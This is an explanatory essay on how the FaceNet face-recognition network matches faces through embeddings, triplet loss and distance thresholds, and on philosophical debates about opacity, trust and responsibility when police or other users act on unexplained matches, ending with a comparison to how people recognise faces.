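# Trusting face-recognition networks that cannot explain their results

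## How FaceNet decides whether two photographs show the same person

Face recognition automatically compares photographs of faces to confirm or discover who someone is. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check passengers against their documents, and police use it to search stored photographs. In the first systems, built in the 1960s, people marked the landmarks of each face by hand (Kim, Jain and Liu, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, 2025). A person with a ruler can at least check the distances between landmarks. Deep neural networks have been the dominant method since the mid-2010s. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic controlled by millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which its makers set by training it on examples instead of choosing each number individually.

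A face-recognition network can classify two photographs as showing the same person, and on good photographs it is usually right. The result comes without an explanation, and the network's makers cannot supply one. Someone must still decide whether to act on it, such as a border officer who can open the gate or call a colleague, or a detective who can follow up a name or put it aside. When may that person accept the unexplained result, and how much evidence do they need that the network is reliable? In some cases, acting on the result may be wrong however rarely the network errs.

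FaceNet, which three researchers at Google published in 2015, is a good example of what a face-recognition network computes, because the paper describes the design and training in detail and later systems keep its basic plan. The products that police forces buy are separate commercial systems, and FaceNet's test results do not apply to them.

### From a photograph to a distance

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) begins with a face detector, a separate program that draws a tight box around the face. Software then crops the photograph to that box and resizes it to a square of 96 to 224 pixels a side, depending on the version of the network. FaceNet only scales and shifts the crop, without first fitting the face to a three-dimensional model as DeepFace, a rival system from 2014, did.

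The crop then passes through a convolutional network as a grid of numbers that give the red, green and blue at each point. In one version, the first layer slides filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the grid and records how strongly each patch matches each of 64 patterns. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, and so responds to larger and more complex arrangements. Training produced these patterns, without anyone choosing them. This version has 22 layers and 140 million parameters. Through the layers, the grid shrinks from 220 by 220 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of patterns grows to 256.

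The final layers condense all this into 128 numbers, and a last step scales them so that their squares add up to one. The resulting list is the face's embedding. It is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius one, in 128 dimensions instead of three. Stored at one byte per number, the embedding takes up 128 bytes.

To compare two photographs, the system computes an embedding for each, subtracts one embedding from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. This squared distance runs from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for points at opposite ends of the sphere. The system bases its decision only on this distance, reporting "same" if it is no greater than a fixed threshold and "different" otherwise.

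Many later systems report the cosine of the angle between two embeddings in place of a distance, and for lists of length one the two measures carry the same information. For embeddings *a* and *b* at an angle θ,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a·b) = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A squared distance of 0 corresponds to a cosine of 1, and a squared distance of 2 corresponds to a cosine of 0, a right angle. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, Schroff and colleagues used a threshold of 1.242. Taken as a squared distance, which is how they define the measure, this is a cosine of 1 − 0.621, or about 0.38, so two embeddings can be as much as about 68 degrees apart and still count as the same person. The 0.38 is a similarity score, not a 38% probability that the faces match.

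The threshold, the distance below which FaceNet counts two photographs as a match, was chosen by experiment rather than derived from anatomy. The researchers divided the test's pairs of photographs into ten parts, picked the distance that worked best on nine of them, and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for each part. The best distance was 1.242 in nine of the rounds and 1.256 in the other. Elsewhere in the same paper, a threshold of 1.1 correctly separates every pair in a handful of pictures with difficult lighting and poses. On the test, a pair at 1.23 and a pair at 0.3 both count as matches, although a change of lighting might have pushed the first above the threshold, which bears on whether a correct match can be called knowledge.

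### Training with triplets

At the start of training the parameters are random and so is the position of every face on the sphere. Training has to bring photographs of one person together and keep other people away from them. FaceNet does this with groups of three photographs, or triplets: an anchor, a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of somebody else). The anchor should lie closer to the positive than to the negative, and closer by at least a set margin, for which Schroff and colleagues chose 0.2. The triplet loss measures how far a triplet falls short of this:

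loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 0.2),

where *d* is the squared distance. Suppose that the anchor and the positive are 0.5 apart. The loss then depends on where the negative lies.

| Distance from anchor to negative | Calculation | Loss | Type of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 | easy |
| 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 | semi-hard |
| 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 | hard |

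The negative at 0.6 is further away than the positive, but by only half the required margin, so a loss of 0.1 remains. At 0.9 the negative is further away than the margin requires, so the triplet adds nothing to the loss. The training program adds up the losses over a batch of photographs, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the total, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that does. It then repeats this with the next batch. The loss allows photographs of one person to spread out over different points, as long as everyone else's photographs stay further away.

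Most randomly drawn triplets are easy, so training on them wastes time. A triplet is harder when the stranger's embedding lies close to the anchor, but searching the whole training set for the closest stranger, called the hardest negative, would take too much computation and mostly find mislabelled or badly taken photographs. Even when the search is limited to a batch, using the hardest negatives early in training can make the network collapse, so that it produces the same output for every face.

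If the embeddings collapse to a single point, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of exactly 0.2. Collapse would therefore reduce the loss for the hard triplet in the table, which is 0.3, but increase it for the semi-hard one, which is 0.1. For this reason, FaceNet's training favours semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin, or between 0.5 and 0.7 in this example. The program looks for them within batches of about 1,800 photographs, which contain around 40 of each person who supplies the positives and a random selection of other faces.

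Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on a scale that was large for its time, using between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people and 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of processors for each training run. However, a version with a different design and 7.5 million parameters did about as well as the one with 140 million. In a trial with a smaller network, increasing the training set from 26 million to 260 million images improved results only slightly.

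On Labeled Faces in the Wild, FaceNet's 140-million-parameter network classified 99.63% of the pairs correctly, a record at the time. That score does not show how well the network would do on other photographs or in a search of millions of faces. The score also depended on a proprietary face detector that re-cropped the test photographs. With a plain crop from the centre of each picture, the same network scored 98.87%, so the detector cut the error rate by about two thirds, from 1.13% to 0.37%. According to the test's labels, the network wrongly rejected 13 same-person pairs, but five of those pairs were mislabelled.

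### Two tasks and two kinds of error

The Labeled Faces in the Wild test measures verification, in which the system compares one face with one claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification instead compares one face with many stored faces, called the gallery. The people it returns as possible matches are called candidates. Kim and colleagues divide identification into closed and open searches. A closed search assumes that the person is in the gallery and ranks the stored faces by similarity. An open search allows for the person's absence from the gallery, so it applies a threshold and may return nobody. An investigator who receives a ranked list without a threshold will see a top candidate even when the person in the photograph was never in the gallery.

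A system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate, which the FaceNet paper calls the false accept rate, is the share of different-person comparisons the system wrongly classifies as "same". The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons it wrongly classifies as "different". For one-to-many searches, NIST, the US standards agency that tests face-recognition algorithms, uses a separate measure of misses called the false negative identification rate. This is the share of searches in which the person is in the gallery but the system does not return them with a score at or above the threshold.

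A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but also rejects more genuine matches. In the FaceNet paper, Schroff and colleagues held out about a million images of people who did not appear in the training data and chose a threshold that wrongly accepted one in a thousand different-person pairs. At that setting, the 140-million-parameter network accepted 87.9% of the same-person pairs. A single accuracy figure such as 99.63% combines the two kinds of error, which may matter very differently to a user. Someone whose phone fails to recognize them loses a few seconds entering a passcode, whereas a false match in a criminal inquiry can put the wrong person under suspicion.

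Deployed systems allow far fewer than one false match per thousand comparisons. Dai, Taha and colleagues, in *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), put their false match rate at one in a million or lower, and note that searches of large galleries may need one in a hundred million. The rates have to be this low because the systems make so many comparisons. At one false match per thousand, a search through a million strangers would return about a thousand false matches.

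### Matching faces and classifying images

Unlike FaceNet, an ordinary image classifier chooses from a list of labels fixed before training, such as the 1,000 kinds of object in the ImageNet collection. The network computes a score for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The label with the largest share is the result. The network cannot give an answer that is not on its list. A classifier trained on the faces of 4,000 people and shown a 4,001st will tend to pick one of the 4,000, a weakness that You, Li and colleagues discuss in *LVFace* (2025).

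A face-recognition network nearly always has to handle people who were not in its training data. Before FaceNet, developers trained a classifier on known people, discarded its final layer, and used the numbers from an earlier layer to describe new faces. Schroff and colleagues objected that this was indirect, because developers could only hope the numbers would work for new people, and inefficient, because there were usually thousands of numbers per face. FaceNet's training directly adjusts the distances between the descriptions of different photographs. The finished network has no list of people and can compare any two faces.

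FaceNet determines only whether two photographs show the same person, not who that person is. The name comes from the record attached to the stored photograph, so if someone filed that photograph under the wrong name, a correct match will identify the wrong person. A user who trusts an identification is therefore trusting those records as well as the network, and accuracy tests of the network don't cover the records.

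### What has changed since 2015

Developers have largely stopped using triplets. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, pointed out that the number of possible triplets grows very rapidly with the training set and that good semi-hard examples are difficult to find. Their method returns to training the network as a classifier. During training, every known person has a centre on the sphere, and the loss depends on the angle between a photograph's embedding and each centre. Before computing the loss, the program adds 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the photograph and the right centre. A photograph 30 degrees from its own centre is treated as if it were 59 degrees away, so the network has to move it much closer to get a low loss. After training, the developers discard the centres and keep the part of the network that produces the embedding, which has 512 numbers in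 ArcFace. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that such losses, called margin-based softmax losses, dominated the best results, and *FunFace* (2026) still describes them as the most common choice.

The type of network is changing more slowly. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch influence every other one from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only neighbouring points. Convolutional networks still dominated the field in March 2025, when a transformer trained by You and colleagues at ByteDance took first place on the academic leaderboard of a large face-recognition challenge. It scored slightly higher than the best convolutional network in their comparison, 98.49% against 98.16% on the challenge's multiracial test. Among newer work, *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver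 and Riggan, 2026) builds on a transformer to match poor surveillance images, while Dai and colleagues tested transformers alongside a convolutional network.

Researchers who report results "with FaceNet" may be using a public network of a later design. *A Comparative Transfer-Learning Study of CNN Backbones for Partial Face Recognition* (2026), for example, uses one trained on about 3.3 million images of 9,131 people, a small fraction of the number of images Google used. The 2015 network's 99.63% accuracy is a poor guide to how well this later network performs, and vice versa.

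### Why nobody can read the numbers

Nothing in the triplet loss ties any single number in an embedding to a facial feature such as the width of the nose. The loss depends only on the distances between points on a sphere. Rotating the whole sphere would change the individual numbers but leave every distance, and therefore the loss, the same. The length of the embedding was a practical choice. Schroff and colleagues tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers and found no statistically significant difference in performance.

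An experiment with later networks supports this. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, took two separately trained networks, one of them an ArcFace model, and used embeddings from the first to search a gallery of embeddings from the second. On frontal photographs, the search put the right person first in 0.57% of cases. They then found a single rotation that lined up the two sets of embeddings for 70% of the people and applied it to the other 30%. This put the right person first in 98.53% of cases. The two networks had arranged the faces in much the same pattern, but along different axes. The experiment did not include FaceNet, but the argument from rotation applies to it too. FaceNet identifies a person by the position of their embedding relative to other embeddings, which a user cannot see from one list of 128 numbers.

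Schroff and colleagues write of treating the network "as a black box" when they turn to the loss function, because training needs only the photographs that go in and the distances that come out. The paper does list the layers of its main networks with their sizes. But Google's engineers could print out every parameter and every intermediate value for a given pair of photographs and still have no statement about eyes or chins. Kim and colleagues describe the embeddings of current systems as "highly discriminative but opaque". The networks blend scars, expression, age and whatever else is visible into one list of numbers, and it is hard to recover afterwards which of these contributed to a match.

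## What users cannot see, and what it means to trust a result anyway

FaceNet's unreadable numbers are an example of what philosophers call opacity, a user's inability to know or survey the steps by which a system reached its result. The standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to that person if a being of their kind could never know all of those elements.

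Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, and it can change. A face-recognition network becomes less opaque to a detective who takes a course in machine learning. The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader counts a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include. In a face match, the value of one parameter out of 140 million hardly matters to anyone. It would matter a good deal if the network had responded to identical glasses on two different men. Much of the argument about trust is about which facts of this kind a user, or someone the user can ask, has to know.

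Humphreys considered simulations essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. FaceNet seems to fit this description, because reading out its 140 million parameters nonstop at one a second would take nearly four and a half years. Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the obstacle, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a deep network is fully transparent as mathematics, because every weight is open to inspection, but it lacks an interpretation that connects its parts to the things it is about.

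Even the engineers don't have such an interpretation. Boge and Paul Grünke added another level to Humphreys's definitions to cover such cases. They call a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know every relevant element.

### Secrecy, lack of training and size

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity, which need different remedies. One is deliberate secrecy. Google published FaceNet's design and training method but kept the trained parameters and the photographs to itself. It could release them, and a police force can require similar disclosure in its contract with a vendor. Another is lack of technical training. Disclosure does little for an officer who cannot read code, but a course or an independent expert can help.

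The remaining source of opacity is the network's size and form. Training produces a network that cannot be broken down into the kind of reasons people give each other, even by experts with full access to it.

Nobody can explain how the network gets from a face to an embedding, but the vendor knows the threshold, the test results and the age of the software, and may prefer not to disclose them. A vendor can easily blur this difference by saying that "nobody can explain how it works."

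### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. A system can have one of these without the others.

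Creel notes that a network trained on examples involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. The 2015 paper gives the triplet loss used to train FaceNet, but nobody has written down the rule by which the finished network turns a face into 128 numbers, because no programmer devised it. Similarly, the code's instructions for multiplying and adding are readable, but no one can say how the pattern of parameters carries out the learned rule.

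Transparency is much easier to achieve for a single run. In a police search, run transparency means knowing which photograph the analyst submitted and whether anyone had sharpened it, how the software cropped the face, which version and gallery it used, and who else was on the list of candidates. A police force can record all of this without understanding the network. The record can also expose mistakes that no study of the parameters would reveal, such as a crop of a bystander's face.

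The table sets out what different people typically know about one match from such a search, with a phone owner added for comparison.

| Person | Usually knows | Lacks, though someone else may know it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at the vendor | Design, parameters, training photographs, internal test results | The photograph that the police submitted, any editing, the circumstances of the case |
| Police analyst | The submitted photograph, the gallery, the candidates and their scores | The training photographs, the parameters, often what a given score is worth |
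| Arresting officer | A name, a stored photograph, perhaps a score | The other candidates, the quality of the submitted photograph, the software's error rates |
| Phone owner | Whether the phone opened | The threshold, the error rates for people who look like the owner |
| Person matched | Perhaps only the accusation | Whether a search took place, with which photograph, and whom else it returned |

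None of these people can say which facial features made the two embeddings similar. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people who deal with them. People can't name the features because of how the system works, while the gaps in the right-hand column come from their situations. A phone call or a disclosure rule could fill many of those gaps.

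### Relying, accepting, believing and trusting

People often act on opaque results and call this trust, although they may be doing different things. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, with no further attitude towards it. Phone owners rely on the face lock when they keep a banking app behind it. Acceptance is using a result as a premise in reasoning or action, whether or not one fully believes it. A detective can accept a face match as a reason to check whether the candidate was in town, while doubting that the match is correct.

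Belief is harder to control than acceptance. The detective can choose to accept the match for an afternoon and drop it in the evening, but cannot choose to believe it in the same way. Epistemic trust is taking a source's word as a reason to believe something without checking it. An officer trusts the result in this sense if he thinks "it's him" because the system returned the man's name, but not if he reaches the same view from phone records and a confession.

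These attitudes need different amounts of support. Accepting a result for a limited purpose requires only enough reliability for that purpose. If police use a match only as a lead and it points to the wrong man, they lose little more than an afternoon checking his alibi. Duede makes a similar point about science, where opacity mainly causes trouble when researchers treat a network's output as a finding that needs justifying. In one of Duede's examples, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a mathematical knot from its geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance. The researchers worked out which three geometric quantities contributed most to the predictions, and this led them to a conjecture about how the properties are related. The conjecture still needed a proof, and the proof did not depend on the network.

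A candidate from a face search can play the same role in an investigation if other evidence provides the grounds for an arrest. Investigators can easily get this wrong by relying on a witness who picks the candidate out of a set of photographs. The witness may only be confirming that the candidate looks like the man in the video, which is why the software returned him.

More trust is not always better. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a paper on how people use advice from AI systems, cites a principle from automation research that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, because too much trust leads to misuse of a system and too little leads to disuse.

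### A phone and a printed candidate

Many philosophers use "trust" to mean something more demanding than reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe it as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as responsibility, commitment or goodwill. In her classic essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that when we trust people we depend on their goodwill and they can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us.

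In papers from 1985 and 1991, John Hardwig applied the idea of trust to knowledge. Members of a large research team cannot check all of each other's work, so either only the team as a whole knows the result, or each member knows it partly by trusting colleagues in place of some of the evidence. Hardwig meant trust in a moral sense, which covers a colleague's honesty as well as their skill. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) gives a less demanding account, in which trusting something means no longer questioning whether it is reliable. A climber can trust a rope in this way.

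Suppose a phone opens for its owner's cousin. On Baier's account, the owner may be disappointed in the phone but has not been betrayed by it, because it never had any goodwill towards them. The manufacturer may have betrayed them, if its staff knew that the lock often opens for relatives and kept quiet. Hardwig's account applies only indirectly, to any claims about error rates that the owner has accepted on the manufacturer's word. Nguyen's account best describes the owner's daily behaviour, since few people wonder whether the lock is sound each time they use their phone. Their experience supports this attitude less than it seems to, because they notice every time the phone fails to recognize them but have no sign that it would open for a stranger until one tries.

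An officer holding a printed sheet with a candidate's name and photograph is closer to the situation Hardwig describes. The officer takes the analyst's word that the search was done properly, the analyst takes the vendor's word about the software, and both may depend on testers they have never met. Any of these people could betray the officer, for instance by retouching the photograph before the search without saying so. In Hardwig's teams, though, somebody holds each piece of the evidence. Here, the testers know how often the software errs over many comparisons, but no one in the chain can say why the network chose this candidate. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude does not settle when trust is wise. An officer could take that attitude towards the sheet, but it would be a mistake.

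### Koskinen's argument

The missing link in the officer's chain also appears in science, where researchers use networks to classify images and predict measurements. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds an argument on it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers depend on work that they cannot check, and they can manage this dependence only through trust, because they need their colleagues to be honest and careful.
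2. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards someone who can answer for what they do. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, not the bridge.
3. Trust in the makers of an instrument is reasonable only if someone among them understands how it works and can take informed responsibility for it.
4. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands what a deep network has learned.

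Researchers who use such a network therefore depend on it without being able to reasonably trust anyone behind it to know what matters. Koskinen says that the network becomes a kind of "quasi-agent", which fills a colleague's role in the research but cannot take responsibility as a colleague can. Koskinen concludes that the prevailing philosophical account of how scientists rely on one another does not cover their use of these networks, but does not tell them to stop using them.

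Torsten Wilholt, another philosopher of science, argues that researchers constantly weigh one risk of error against another, and that their colleagues have to trust them to do so acceptably. In face recognition, someone at the vendor or the police force makes such a choice when setting the threshold, and can defend it. But training also determines things that no one chose, such as which pairs of strangers the network tends to confuse. Testers can measure these confusions afterwards, but no one can defend them as a choice they made.

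Koskinen describes an experiment to show how little developers may know. Tom Brown and colleagues printed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. It is still not entirely clear why the patch works. A researcher would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might well miss an equally serious error that looked plausible. False face matches tend to look plausible because the software searches for people who resemble the person in the photograph.

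Koskinen also asks whether a user and a network might together count as one agent, with the human answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for such extended agents if the human can respond when something goes wrong in the tool, but the user of an opaque classifier often cannot. Andy Clark drops this requirement, arguing that nobody monitors their own memory that way, but he still expects people to take care while learning to use a new tool. Koskinen doubts that they can take enough care with a tool that neither they nor anyone they trust understands.

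### Is reliability enough?

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that people can depend on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it. The example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists use although no one can say how it arrives at a given shape. Ortmann holds that researchers may rely on such a network if trustworthy researchers have tested it adequately and the tests compellingly establish that it is reliable in the context at hand. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also defends AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge, and gives up the principle that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

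Ortmann's account still requires trust, but in the people who tested the network rather than the people who built it. This is an advantage because testers need to understand only the test. An agency such as NIST can count a system's errors on photographs of known people without knowing anything about its parameters. But the requirement that the tests fit the context is strict. Good results on passport photographs do not establish reliability on frames from a shop's ceiling camera. Proteins are also a favourable example, since laboratories can determine a protein's shape by other methods and compare the results. In a criminal case, the only check on a candidate is the rest of the investigation, which may have produced little evidence.

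Koskinen had already considered a view close to Ortmann's, Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, on which a result is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. Koskinen objects that this view does not distinguish trust from reliance or address who is responsible. Duede, in another paper, accepts that scientists can be justified in believing a network reliable but argues that the basis for this belief is new, because it cannot be reduced to trust in instruments or trust in experts. If Duede is right, Koskinen has found a real gap in the theory, even though the practice may be sound.

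### What does taking responsibility require?

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) disputes the premise that people must understand how an instrument works internally to take responsibility for it. He argues that this premise assumes internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. Applied to a network, internalism would require that someone be able to survey its internal steps. Peters proposes a weaker condition, that people be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers can often meet that condition with an opaque network.

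Peters offers two counterexamples to the stronger condition. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they do not fully understand why the child does things. Researchers cannot survey their own thinking, so the stronger condition would absurdly imply that no researcher could take responsibility for their own conclusions.

The example of the child does not give Peters's argument enough support. The parents' liability means that someone will pay for the broken window, but it gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in reply to Peters, arguing that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility. The example of the researcher is harder to dismiss. Koskinen responds that scientists justify a claim publicly, with reasons that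 others can examine, and that these reasons need not retrace the thinking that led to the claim. An opaque network's results may have no such independent justification.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to the plaques she noticed and mention her training and her record of accurate diagnoses, but neither she nor anyone else can be sure that the plaques led to her diagnosis. Peters thinks a network with a good test record and a second program that highlights what mattered in the image could support its results in much the same way. Besides showing that the network is reliable, he thinks developers must have experts validate it, work with scientists on its design, keep monitoring it, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what it does. He adds that trust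 and responsibility come in degrees, so research that depends on an opaque network might deserve somewhat less trust than research without one, rather than none.

### Disagreements about words and about needs

Some of these disputes would disappear if the participants stopped using the word "trust". Baier and Nguyen could agree on every fact about the phone, including that it has no goodwill and that its owner uses it without questioning it. Durán and Pozzi list other definitions, including one on which trusting an AI system means relying on it without monitoring it, and another on which people really trust its designers. Choosing between these definitions doesn't affect whether the lock is safe. Koskinen and Peters agree that developers must answer for the harm their systems do, and their disagreement over whether to call this responsibility epistemic as well as moral is largely about wording.

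Their disagreement about understanding also divides Sam Baron and Fan, whose dispute Robertson (2025) discusses in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. Baron holds that trust in an unexplainable system can be appropriate if it has a sound inductive basis, such as a long record of success, while Fan holds that opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. For a face match, the question is whether outside tests can replace an understanding of the network. A test on a million photographs may contain few pairs like the two men with identical glasses, so the network could confuse such pairs and still have a low error rate. Someone who knew that the network responds to glasses could warn of this. Once testers think of the possibility, they can add pairs with matching glasses, and Ortmann's standard then works well. But Koskinen's worry remains unanswered for failures that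 nobody has yet thought to test for.

How much this matters depends on the user. A phone owner needs a low rate of false matches and a passcode for when the lock fails, and gains little from knowing how the network works. An arresting officer needs tests under conditions like those of the case, a record of the search, and an analyst who will answer questions about it. Someone the software has wrongly matched gains nothing from hearing that it is usually right, and needs details to dispute and a person who must respond. von Eschenbach (2021) argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that transparency is necessary for trust, but also that it is more fruitful to make the surrounding system of people and institutions trustworthy. For the person matched, this would mean access to the submitted photograph, the full list of candidates, and the name of whoever decided to act on the match,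 none of which requires anyone to interpret the 128 numbers.

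## The comparison with people, who cannot explain how they recognise faces either

Peters's neuroradiologist cannot be sure what led her to a diagnosis, and anyone who recognizes a friend across the street is in the same position. People accept each other's word in such cases, so it can seem unfair to ask more of a network that is right more often. Applied to faces, the argument goes:

1. People know a friend's face without being able to say how they know it.
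2. Other people accept their word for it.
3. A face-recognition network is at least as accurate as people are.
4. It is therefore a double standard to demand an explanation from the network.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued that critics of algorithmic decision tools in general apply a double standard. They suspect that these critics expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. Some psychologists agree. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think algorithms worry the public more than judges, recruiters and doctors do because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

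Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms to be explained, but in the way people explain themselves to each other, by citing beliefs and aims rather than brain cells. An officer might say, for example, "I stopped him because I took him for the man in the video." The equivalent for a police search might be that the man's photograph was the closest in the gallery to the picture from the shop, with no mention of the network's millions of parameters. Any police analyst can already say that much, so Zerilli and colleagues' conclusion is milder than the one in the list.

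### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made faces a standard example of knowledge that people cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills such as cycling. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may have the wrong idea of how she does it. She relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride, and she would ride badly or not at all if she turned her full attention to those movements. In the same way, people rely on the features of a face while attending to the person.

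Polanyi points out that a description of a friend usually fits millions of other people, though we could tell the friend from any of them at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Sometimes even a real photograph is not enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold and recognized him only in a film of him walking about.

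Polanyi came to believe that all knowledge rests on something like this. Preston (2022) argues that the problems Polanyi applied the model to do not share one pattern, and that it suits some better than others. The argument about networks depends only on the example of faces, which later research supports. *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, Nagel's (2023) lecture to the American Philosophical Association, reports estimates that an average adult can recognize about 5,000 people, usually in less than a second. We have no introspective access to how we do it. Nagel was trying to explain what knowledge is, and she uses FaceNet as a model of a recognizer whose judgements could not easily have been wrong. Her account of human recognition supplies the best evidence that people cannot explain how they recognize faces, though she was not arguing that networks should be excused from explaining their results.

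That claim is hard to dispute. If anything, the network is less mysterious than the friend, because engineers can print out every value it computes. Gillies, in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), thinks we probably know more about how neural networks work than about how the brain works.

### Friends and strangers

People are much worse at recognising unfamiliar faces than familiar ones. Nagel describes a 2011 study in which Jenkins and colleagues collected 20 photographs of each of two blonde Dutch celebrities from the internet and printed them in greyscale on cards. They asked 20 British participants to sort the 40 shuffled cards into one pile per person, without telling them how many people there were. Nobody produced the correct two piles. The median participant made between seven and eight piles, and one made sixteen. When 20 Dutch participants, who knew the celebrities, did the same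 task, almost all sorted the cards perfectly.

The British participants rarely put the two women in the same pile, making less than one such mistake each on average. In the terms used for networks, they made many false non-matches and few false matches. The study therefore does not show that people readily take one stranger for another, which is the more dangerous error in a police inquiry. Other experiments come closer to police work. Nagel cites research in which people struggled to match an unfamiliar face to one of ten photographs, even with the person standing in front of them. Noyes and Hill report in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* that people err on about 20% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces under good conditions. Passport officers do no better as a group than students, and training helps little.

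Familiarity also affects whether other people should accept someone's word. Nagel (2023) says in *Knowledge possession and knowledge transmission*, a handout for an Oxford lecture, that a listener gains knowledge from a speaker only if the listener's trust is rational. People usually have a sense of which subjects they can take a particular speaker's word on. The sociologist John Heritage calls these subjects the speaker's epistemic territory. A woman's husband is within her epistemic territory, so we would believe her if she picked him out in a blurred video. We should give much less weight to her word about a man who once ran past her in the dark, because he is outside it.

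A network comparing two photographs is usually more like a stranger with an enormous amount of practice than like the wife. Knowing a face partly means having learned how that particular face changes with age, mood and lighting, which differs from person to person. A network learns from training how faces vary in general, but a police gallery may hold only one photograph of the person in question.

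### Whether the network is more accurate

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, people score 97.5%, against 97.0% for the earlier network DeepFace and 99.63% for FaceNet. Nagel calls FaceNet's performance superhuman on this basis. But Noyes and Hill relay a warning from the face-recognition researchers O'Toole and Phillips that computer scientists often report human accuracy after averaging many people's judgements of each pair. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, so it gives a better result than a typical person would achieve. Such studies also tend to ignore whether participants already knew the faces, which matters for a test made from news photographs. Both practices raise the human score, so a typical person comparing strangers probably trails FaceNet by more than two percentage points.

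In 2018, Phillips and colleagues compared people and networks more carefully, using 20 difficult pairs of frontal face photographs. They tested students, "super-recognizers" with an unusual natural talent for faces, and forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally and could use their normal tools. They also tested four networks developed between 2015 and 2017. The 2015 network performed about as well as the median student, and the newest performed about as well as the median forensic examiner, so roughly half the examiners did better.

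Twenty pairs is a small test, and we cannot tell from it how networks or people would do with poor images from a ceiling camera. The result is also out of date. The networks had improved from student to examiner level in about two years, and developers have continued to improve them, while there is no reason to think that people have become better at the task. For good frontal photographs of strangers, we can safely accept that a current network is at least as accurate as nearly anyone who might replace it.

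This is harder to grant for familiar faces. Nagel notes that people can easily recognize someone they know in a brief, low-quality, black-and-white security video. Software that South Wales Police used between October 2017 and March 2018 rejected 60% of the images officers submitted because their quality was too poor, and many of these were phone pictures of security footage. Newer systems handle bad images better, but most of the tests in which networks match or outperform people use strangers' faces.

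The comparison with people mixes two different tasks. People deserve to be believed without an explanation when they recognize someone they know, but the network's advantage is in comparing people whom nobody present knows. Unexplained human judgements about strangers were never a good standard for judging the network.

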